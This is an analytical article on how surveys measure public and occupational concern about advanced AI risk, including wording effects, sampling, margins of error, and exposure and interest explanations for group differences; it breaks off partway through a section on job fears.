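# Age, cohort and occupational differences in attitudes toward advanced AI risk

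## How surveys measure concern about advanced AI

Advanced AI risk is the chance that highly capable artificial intelligence will cause large-scale harm, ranging from mass job loss to loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. Surveys find that worry about these harms varies with age, education, occupation and country, and that people who build AI answer differently from the general public. Any explanation of these differences must first consider how pollsters measure concern, because the same group can appear alarmed on one question and relaxed on another.

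By the autumn of 2026, most Americans were worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 30 September, found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat) and 25% unconcerned. Asked to choose which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. Other polls from those weeks had similar results. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The Reuters/Ipsos figure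 measures doubt about companies' precautions rather than fear for human survival.

### The main kinds of question

The simplest survey questions ask how people feel about AI in general. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Because the question doesn't specify a harm, someone thinking of fake videos and someone thinking of extinction can give the same answer, so the result is weak evidence about attitudes toward advanced AI risk.

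Researchers also ask people to forecast AI's effects. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February what effect AI would have over the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected a negative effect and 16% a positive one. For themselves, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one, so some people seem to expect AI to be better for them than for society.

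Extinction questions, which cover AI either ending or permanently disempowering humanity, come in three forms that are easy to confuse. Pollsters can ask whether the outcome is possible, how concerned people are about it, as Quinnipiac did, or how probable they think it is. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll of the first kind, in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Answers to the three forms may not agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may be more concerned, given the stakes, than someone who puts it at 20% but has stopped thinking about it.

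Quinnipiac's wording also makes it easy to express concern. It asks, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", and both "could" and "potentially" soften the claim. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That reading seems fair if "risk" includes very small risks.

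Pollsters also ask workers whether they fear for their own jobs, and ask people what governments or companies should do about AI. The policy questions tend to produce the largest majorities. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. Such support does not require much fear, since a person who expects AI to go well can still want it inspected.

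These questions measure different things, so the ranking of groups can change from one to the next. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that in February adults under 30 were the most likely to expect a negative effect on society (48%) and those aged 65 and over the least likely (35%). On Pew's mood question in June, the oldest group had the highest figure (59%), though Pew describes it as on a par with the under-30s (55%). The difference between the two questions is partly due to their answer options. The forecast question let people answer "not sure", which 21% of the oldest group and 8% of the youngest did, while the mood question had no such option. Excluding the unsure, the negative shares on the forecast question become about 52% for the youngest group and 44% for the oldest, which removes roughly five of the thirteen points between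 them.

Questions about jobs can also mislead, because many older respondents don't work. In February and March the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked how worried people were that AI could make them lose their job or some of their hours. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 29% of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 8% of those 65 and over, but 73% of the older group were not working. Among people with jobs, the shares were about 33% and 30%, though the second figure is based on only about 80 people. Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most worried about their own work. But when the centre asked that summer about AI's effect on employment in general, the under-30s were the most negative, at 69%.

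### How wording moves the answers

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording mattered. All five found more people negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap varied widely. Three of the five appear here as examples, with Pew's February forecast question added.

| Survey and question | Negative | Middle answer | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June: concerned or excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
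| Pew, February: effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Annenberg, June–July: effect on the U.S. over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |

Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, and this appears to reduce the positive share more than the negative share. On Pew's mood question, which has a middle option, 52% gave a negative answer and 9% a positive one. On Quinnipiac's harm-or-good question, the shares were 55% and 34%. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that a good part of Pew's middle group would lean favourable if an interviewer pressed them. A headline based on the ratio of negative to positive answers therefore depends heavily on the answer options, since that ratio is nearly six to one for Pew and about 1.6 to one for Quinnipiac.

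Surveys differ even on the share of people who view AI negatively. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, with the other half somewhere in between or unsure. A month later, WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reported a poll in which 57% viewed AI negatively. The 18-point difference probably does not reflect a change in opinion over that month.

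Forcing people to choose between two worries can understate how many hold the one they rank second. In Quinnipiac's poll, 33% of Americans chose AI acting on its own as the greater worry, against 52% for the alternative. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Both results can be true, because people who rank autonomous agents second may still worry about them a good deal. YouGov (2026) instead let 1,099 citizens tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical", but these groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added up.

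Far fewer people mention AI when surveys ask them to name risks in their own words. A 2024 report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cited earlier studies in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents brought up AI unprompted. These figures predate the events of 2025 and 2026 and would probably be higher now. Still, the gap between them and 73% shows that people agree with a worry an interviewer names more readily than they volunteer it. Such agreement is a weak measure of salience, meaning how much the issue matters to people compared with other issues.

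The severity of the harm described in a question may also affect the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares four surveys from 2023 that asked about AI and work. Grace and colleagues suggest that harsher scenarios draw less agreement. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 47% of AI researchers saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in automation that leaves most people economically powerless. In the other two surveys, however, the harsher wording drew more concern, with 68% troubled by "mass unemployment" and only 50% by the milder-sounding "replacement of jobs". Severity can explain at most part of the variation, and the four surveys also differed in whom they asked.

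Estimates of the probability of extinction can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2022, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, or 1 in 50. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first showed ten reference odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails and 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning, and then asked participants to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller.

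The follow-up changed both the number format and the list of examples, so it cannot show which one lowered the estimates. The format alone could have done so. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" more threatening than "5%", so a person with a vague sense of slight danger might pick a smaller number in the "1 in X" format. That effect is unlikely to explain a factor of 600,000, however, and the list of rare events seems the more likely cause. Either way, most of these respondents had no stable number in mind. A public median of 2% or 10% is therefore weak evidence of how probable people think extinction is. It may still be useful for comparing groups, provided every group answered in the same format. Wording also affects AI researchers' forecasts, though their familiarity with numbers may reduce the effect somewhat.

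### Who answers, and how many

The surveys in Roser's comparison all use probability samples. Quinnipiac calls random telephone numbers. The other four use probability-based panels, which pollsters recruit mostly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses and inviting people to take surveys online. Unlike opt-in panels, which accept anyone who signs up, these panels don't take volunteers. Pollsters using either kind of panel then weight the results, counting members of under-represented groups more heavily until the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for people who click at random or lie about who they are.

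Whether a survey uses an opt-in sample or a probability sample matters particularly for claims about young people. Roser's cautionary example is a survey item calling the Holocaust a myth. One in five young adults agreed with it in an opt-in poll, but only 3% did in Pew's probability panel.

Differences in recruitment may also explain why surveys on AI and jobs disagree about age. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. In May, a CBS News survey of 2,064 adults found younger people less likely than older ones to foresee job losses, and CBS suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. YouGov, which conducted that survey, recruits people who sign up. In June, Pew's probability panel found that 73% of under-30s expected fewer jobs,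 about the same as people aged 30 to 64, compared with 63% of those 65 and over. Wording and age brackets differ across the three surveys, so recruitment may not be the reason they disagree. But the two probability samples, Quinnipiac's and Pew's, both found the young at least as pessimistic as the old, and so neither showed the pattern that CBS was trying to explain.

Even a good sample gives blurry results for small groups. The Annenberg centre interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 and reports a margin of error of ±3.48 points for the whole sample. Only 213 of the 1,320 were aged 18 to 29. Weighting adds to the uncertainty, because when some respondents count for more than others the sample carries less information than its size suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, here 1.67, which means that 1,320 interviews are worth about 790 from a simple random sample.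 The 95% margin for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(design effect × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

If *p* is one half (the worst case) and the design effect is the same within each group, this gives margins of about ±8.7 points for the 213 young adults and ±7.5 points for the 289 adults aged 65 and over. The margin for the gap between the groups is the square root of the sum of the squares of these margins, about 11.4 points, and a smaller gap could easily be chance. The centre's summer survey has nine questions on which the two age groups can be compared.

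| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 18–29 | 65+ | Gap | Above 11.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 74% | 70% | 4 | No |
| Negative effect on privacy and data security | 72% | 64% | 8 | No |
| Negative effect on children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 | No |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 70% | 57% | 13 | Yes |
| Negative effect on the U.S. overall | 47% | 30% | 17 | Yes |
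| Negative effect on employment and jobs | 69% | 50% | 19 | Yes |
| Negative effect on accuracy of news and information online | 63% | 43% | 20 | Yes |
| Negative effect on education and skills | 51% | 29% | 22 | Yes |
| Negative effect on the environment | 67% | 35% | 32 | Yes |

Even a gap above the threshold is imprecise. The 17-point age gap in views of AI's overall effect is compatible with a true difference of about 6 to 28 points. To reduce the margin of error on a gap to 5 points, a survey with this design effect would need nearly 1,300 people in each age group, almost as many as Annenberg interviewed in total.

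Individual answers also change more than the totals do. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in both late winter and summer, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's overall effect was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Over the same months, the share of the whole sample giving a negative answer went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Some of the individual movement must be noise, which weakens any measured correlation between attitudes to AI and a person's income, schooling or politics.

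### Three explanations and a doubt

Three competing explanations could account for the differences that remain after these checks. The first is that contact with AI, through use, news, study or work on it, shapes how dangerous people think it is (exposure). The second is that people respond to what they stand to gain or lose from AI in income, career, investments or local costs (interests). The third is that their answers stem from lasting commitments and outlooks, such as trust in institutions, political ideology, religion and optimism about technology (values).

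All three assume there is something substantial to explain, but there is good reason to doubt it. In Pew's February survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI is advancing too quickly, although 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. The party gap is also modest. Roser notes that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans in Pew's June survey were more concerned than excited. An Economist/YouGov poll in May found 51% pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) described the sentiment as cutting across political and demographic groups.

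Events can shift attitudes in every age group at once. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, the share more concerned than excited rose by 13 to 16 points in all four of Pew's age groups. By comparison, those groups differed by at most 12 points in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do them more harm than good rose 11 points in under a year. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Changing the answer options can also nearly quadruple the positive share, so a gap of five or ten points between two groups can look minor beside the effects of timing and question design.

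The wording part of this argument is weaker than it seems. If a question's wording raises both groups' answers by 20 points, the gap between them doesn't change. Wording can create a gap only when groups react to it differently. Older adults did react differently to the "not sure" option, but that accounted for less than half of the age difference on Pew's forecast question. The Annenberg results are even harder to dismiss. Young adults were the more negative group on all nine questions, and six of the nine gaps clear the threshold, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

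Small gaps in small samples are also poor evidence that groups agree. The four-point age gap on regulation is compatible with anything from a 15-point lead for the young to a 7-point lead for the old. Pew's finding on pace is much better evidence because its sample was about four times as large. The doubt is therefore strongest about what people want done about AI, at least by age, and weakest about what they expect AI to do. By party, the Annenberg gap on regulation was wide, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. Events also don't always affect all groups equally. Gallup found that Americans became less favorable toward AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes, especially young adults.

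## The exposure explanation: use, knowledge and education

Researchers have argued both that contact with AI makes people less afraid of it and that it makes them more afraid. The first argument is that people who have never used AI imagine something from a film, and that with experience they come to see it as a tool that drafts emails and makes mistakes. Gottfried and colleagues found that when Americans think of AI, about three in ten first think of chatbots and one in ten of robots or science fiction. The academic form of this argument is the knowledge-deficit model. *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners* says the model implies that factual knowledge reduces irrational fears and helps people recognise AI's benefits, but notes that the model has many critics. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*,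 cite several studies consistent with the model. In Germany, people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits, and in the United States, graduate students in computing were more positive about AI than the public.

One version of the exposure explanation is that contact with AI alarms people by showing them what it can do and how poorly anyone understands it. A Polish hospital manager interviewed for *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* said, "The more we know, the more critically we approach AI." The study interprets this to mean that technical familiarity reveals error rates and legal liabilities that laypeople do not notice. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) offers some support for a similar claim about catastrophic risk. It found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned.

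Both versions could be true, because one is mostly about using chatbots and the other is mostly about hearing arguments that AI might end humanity, and people can do either without the other.

### Use and awareness

The best evidence that using AI reassures people comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. In its June–July 2026 survey, 29% of heavy users, 40% of light users and 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years. Heavy users had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and non-users had not used it at all. The margin of error on the gap between heavy users and non-users is about 10 points after accounting for the survey's design effect, so the 25-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

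Age does not explain the gap between users and non-users. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to be non-users (34%, against 15% of under-30s), but they were also the least negative age group, so comparing people of the same age would probably widen the gap. Income could explain a little of it. In Pew's February survey, 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots and 33% expected AI to harm society, compared with 41% and 40% of lower-income adults. But even if every user had a high income and every non-user a low one, those figures would produce a gap of only 7 points.

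The pattern looked weaker in Annenberg's spring survey, where the negative shares were 34% for heavy users, 47% for light users and 46% for non-users. Much of the difference comes from the 23% of non-users who said they were not sure. Excluding unsure respondents, the spring figures become about 36%, 51% and 60%, close to the summer pattern.

When the survey named a particular harm, however, the gap often shrank or disappeared.

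| Expect a negative effect on (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| The environment | 54% | 47% | 46% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

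Heavy users were just as pessimistic as non-users about jobs and privacy, and they did not seem less worried about their own work. In the spring survey, 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users feared that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours, though 43% of the non-users were not working. But heavy users expected more good from AI. In the same survey, 72% of them expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Their milder overall verdict therefore seems to come largely from expecting more benefits, which is a weaker kind of reassurance than the theory predicts.

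Pew's results on awareness are similar. Among adults who had heard a lot about AI, 39% expected it to harm society and 20% expected a positive effect. Among those who had heard a little, the shares were 41% and 13%. Of those who had heard nothing, half were unsure, 25% expected a negative effect and 10% a positive one, though this group had only 127 people and a margin of error of 10 points. Hearing about AI seems to make people more likely to have an opinion without moving them toward a particular one.

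Groups with high chatbot use also have very different outlooks, which exposure alone cannot explain. Asian Americans have the highest use in Pew's data, at 70%, and are the only racial or ethnic group more likely to expect AI to be good for them personally (41%) than bad (20%). Adults under 30 use chatbots almost as much but are the most negative age group.

These surveys also provide little evidence about attitudes to loss of control or extinction. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies of attitudes to AI, found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was almost absent from the empirical work. In one survey, YouGov asked more broadly about concern that "a technology" would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41%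 of all Americans. This result doesn't show that working with technology makes people more or less concerned about extinction, although "technology industry" covers many jobs unrelated to AI.

### Knowledge

Use is a poor proxy for knowledge. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reported a July survey of 5,154 adults in which 59% of all respondents and 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample 48%, about the score expected from guessing on every statement. The survey did not use a probability sample, but recruitment is unlikely to have hidden a large advantage for daily users. Using AI seems to make people feel informed without teaching them much about how it works.

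Studies of knowledge and attitudes mostly ask people to rate their own knowledge. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found that of 76 studies that measured physicians' and trainees' knowledge of AI, 66 relied on self-ratings and only 10 used a test. A correlation between self-rated knowledge and optimism may show only that confident people are also optimistic. Self-ratings also do not always predict attitudes. In the Polish study, health workers' self-rated knowledge had almost no relation to the barriers they saw to using AI in hospitals, and the strongest correlation reported was −0.08. Some of the people interviewed for that study claimed high knowledge but understood AI only at a popular-science level.

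Even the Rutgers test, which is better than a self-rating, measures knowledge of how AI works. Testing the alarming version would require a quiz on the arguments that advanced AI might escape human control and the replies to them.

### Education

Education is another rough proxy for knowledge, and earlier research led people to expect that better-educated people would worry less about AI. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, summarise research in which better-educated people tend to be more optimistic about AI. Palm and colleagues, reading a partly different set of studies, found no consistent pattern. Recent American surveys suggest that both findings can be right, depending on whether the question is about benefits or risks.

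Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults online in October 2025. Like heavy users, college graduates expected more benefit from AI but saw about as much risk as other people did. The share who saw AI as highly risky for society was 48% among people with a high school education or less, 49% among those with some college and 48% among those with a four-year degree. Among graduates, 28% saw AI as highly beneficial for society and 61% supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 21% and 39% of the least educated group.

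The gap in general concern between college graduates and others is also close to zero. *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, covers 1,007 likely voters polled online in June. In that poll, 57% of graduates and 55% of others were more concerned than excited about AI. Graduates were somewhat less likely to pick the stronger answer, "mostly concerned" (30% against 36%), but a 6-point difference could be due to chance in samples of 320 and 687.

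Graduates may worry slightly more than the public as a whole about AI's effect on the economy. In an Economist/YouGov poll from late May 2026, 32% of graduates took a more negative than positive view of AI's economic effects, compared with 29% of all respondents. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (2026) called this a "stronger sense of foreboding", which is too strong a description of a 3-point difference in a poll of 1,604 people. The question was about the economy rather than jobs, though people closely link the two. In another Economist/YouGov poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, the most common answer at every level of education was that AI would hurt the economy, and 63% of all respondents expected fewer jobs.

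Published results by education are hard to find for questions about extinction. The closest substitute is an AI Policy Institute survey item stating that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. Among graduates, 86% agreed, compared with 82% of others, a difference within the margin of error. Because the statement makes two claims, some people may have agreed mainly with the one about Congress.

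Education did matter for which policy people preferred. Given a choice between a temporary ban on building more powerful AI and mandatory safety measures, 25% of non-graduates and 13% of graduates chose the ban. When the alternative to a ban was no regulation, 63% of both groups chose the ban. Graduates, then, were no less worried about AI but were more willing to trust rules to contain it.

It's unclear whether the gap in expected benefits would remain after controlling for age, income and AI use. The tables from Eom and colleagues and the AI Policy Institute split answers by one characteristic at a time, but these characteristics are correlated. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that use of AI at work rises with education. Support for industry funding also rises with income, from 46% of people earning under $35,000 to 68% of those earning $200,000 or more. Graduates could therefore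 be more optimistic about benefits because of their jobs or salaries rather than anything they learned.

The lack of a gap in perceived risk between graduates and other people is more informative. Graduates use AI more at work, so if using it made people see less danger, graduates should see less danger than others. Either use has little effect on perceived risk, or something else about graduates offsets that effect.

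### Telling people about AI risk

Experiments can test the alarming version more directly, because researchers decide who hears what. The largest is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online studies in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 American and British participants to see five news items about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to see none. In two of the studies, the items about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

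Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does. A few headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible but did not make it people's main worry. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

Arguments had weaker and less predictable effects than headlines in the small polls described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. The research group asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed them one argument, and asked again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round of 40 people, with counterarguments under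 each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, containing only the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it among the most compelling, though it was one of the worst at raising estimates. The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, possibly because it included 5% as an example of experts' estimates, while participants' median starting estimate was 11%. People may have been moving toward the number rather than responding to the argument. AI Impacts describes the polls as casual, and they are weak evidence about what persuades people.

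Longer reading may have more effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. Afterwards, the readers saw AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence that safety testing could prevent harm, with very strong statistical evidence for both changes. But the result for loss of human control, the item closest to the articles' warnings, was inconclusive, and the evidence favoured no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers. The articles seem to have made people's overall view of AI more negative more clearly than they changed specific predictions. This part of the study had no control group, so some of the change could come from being surveyed twice.

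The most dramatic result comes from a March 2026 event at Harvard University, which had the least representative audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that, among the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin. Respondents were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

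The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same bin both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, so it was not representative of the public, and it was unusually worried to begin with. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. There was no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt social pressure to give higher answers, even anonymously.

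Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate, and the average rise was 12 points. Among those who had heard a great deal, the average rise was only 3 points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This is roughly the pattern to expect if people were responding to the arguments, since arguments should move people less when they have heard them before.

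But if hearing the arguments makes people lastingly more worried, those who already knew them should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers, and they did not. Perhaps the title attracted only newcomers who were already alarmed, or perhaps the effect of a persuasive evening fades. Neither the Harvard study nor the other experiments can separate these possibilities, because all of them measured opinions soon after people read or heard the material.

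### Does contact cause the difference?

The gap between users and non-users could instead come from self-selection, with people who like AI choosing to use it and those who distrust it staying away. When Pew asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason. Concerns about data privacy and accuracy came next, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. At least some of these people avoided AI because they were already worried about it.

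Changes between Annenberg's two surveys also fit self-selection. From late winter to summer, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of these non-users with negative views rose from 46% to 54%. The group of heavy users shrank slightly and became less negative, while opinion in the whole sample barely changed. This could happen if disenchanted users stopped using AI and so changed groups, though the shifts within each group are small enough to be due to chance. Because most of the same people answered both surveys, Annenberg's data could show whether those who took up AI became less negative, but its published report does not make that comparison.

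More elaborate statistics do not necessarily show whether exposure changes attitudes or attitudes change exposure. Cremaschi and colleagues modelled a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany as a network showing which answers depend on which. They allowed contact with AI, such as seeing media reports or searching for information, to influence attitudes, but not the reverse. That may be a sensible simplification for their purposes, but it assumes the direction of influence that would have to be proved to support the exposure explanation.

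National trends fit poorly with the idea that using AI reassures people. Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more but viewing it less favorably. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that the share of survey answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" in a set of specific uses rose from 24% before the boom to 30% after it. Use could still have a calming effect that bad news outweighed, but these trends suggest that any such effect is too weak to win people over as use spreads.

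Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of cause and effect, but they are small and rarely cover advanced AI. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people reported growing dependence on AI over more than a year. On a five-point scale, their positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and their negative attitudes from 3.45 to 3.17. Familiarity seems to have made AI both less exciting and less frightening, which neither version of the exposure explanation predicts.

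How contact with AI changes people's attitudes may depend on whether it assists them in their work or could compete with them. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed staff at a state transportation department through a trial of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office tasks. Among those whose outlook stayed stable or improved, the share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%, and worries about privacy also declined. By contrast, *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) found that as Chinese painters experimented more with image generators in the early 2020s, they became less willing to learn to use them well and more worried about losing their individual style and their market.

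## The interests explanation: jobs, occupations and income

According to the interests explanation, people worry about AI in proportion to what they could lose from it and welcome it in proportion to what they could gain. Two people can use AI equally often and still expect very different things from it. A manager who now writes reports in half the time has a reason to like it, while an illustrator whose clients have started making their own pictures has a reason to fear it.

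Political scientists have used similar reasoning to study earlier kinds of automation. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, call the usual version the risk-insurance framework. Under this framework, people who notice that technology puts their jobs or pay at risk want the government to insure them, for example through unemployment benefits. Most of the studies they reviewed found more support for benefits or redistribution among workers at greater risk. The results for retraining were mixed, and the few experiments, which are better at separating cause from effect, found weaker links.

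Research on other economic issues has also found mixed support for self-interest as an explanation of attitudes. *Misattributed Blame*, a paper on attitudes to globalisation, summarises studies in which ethnocentrism, political framing and economic ignorance shaped opinion more than people's own finances did. The paper itself argues that people who lose out economically do have economic grievances but often blame the wrong cause, so a worker who loses a job to a machine may turn against foreign trade. If the same happens with AI, economic interests could matter a good deal without showing up in answers to questions about AI.

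### Measuring automation risk

Testing the explanation requires a measure of automation risk, the extent to which AI could do a job's tasks. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) traces modern measures back to an estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation. Later researchers compared the wording of patents with job descriptions, or matched what AI can do with the abilities each occupation requires.

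Many current measures split a job into tasks, rate each task for what AI can do, and average the ratings. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, explains a widely used scale that Eloundou and colleagues devised. A task scores 1 if a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, could by itself double the speed of the work. It scores 0.5 if doubling the speed would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The following example applies the method to two occupations, using hypothetical tasks and scores.

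| Payroll clerk | Score | Plumber | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer staff emails about pay | 1 | Write quotes for customers | 1 |
| Draft the monthly report | 1 | Order parts and track stock | 0.5 |
| Enter hours into the payroll system | 0.5 | Find leaks | 0 |
| Check payslips for errors | 0.5 | Fit pipes | 0 |
| Settle disputes in person | 0 | Unblock drains | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | Average | 0.3 |

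The plumber's score of 0.3 is too high if the plumber spends most of the day on pipes and drains. If quotes and orders each take up 5% of the plumber's time, weighting the task scores by time gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075. If the clerk spends equal time on each task, the clerk's score stays at 0.6, so the clerk's automation risk is eight times the plumber's rather than twice.

A score of 0.6 measures how much of the clerk's work AI could speed up, not the chance of losing the job. The employer might give a faster clerk more interesting work, or might decide that it needs fewer clerks. A high score therefore shows that someone has a lot at stake, but not whether they should expect to gain or lose. Economists often call such scores "exposure", though a worker can have a high score without ever having used AI.

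Actual use also falls short of what the scores suggest. Eloundou and colleagues gave the highest score to authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies, but Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for this task. A German measure gives tax clerks a score of 100% because software can do virtually all their core tasks. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) defends that score as methodologically coherent but notes that regulation, demand and changes within organisations affect whether employers automate the work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use more directly by asking workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they used AI for.

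### Who fears for their own job

Language models are better at office work than manual work, so if workers understand their own interests, office workers should now worry more about their jobs than manual workers do. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. This is some of the best evidence for the interests explanation, because earlier automation mostly threatened routine manual work. But 84% of the Indian sample was white-collar, and the sample was also highly educated and unusually worried about automation, so pooling the four countries may have widened the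 gap.

A March Quinnipiac University poll of Americans shows a similar gap. The figures for job fears and AI use at work cover only people with jobs.

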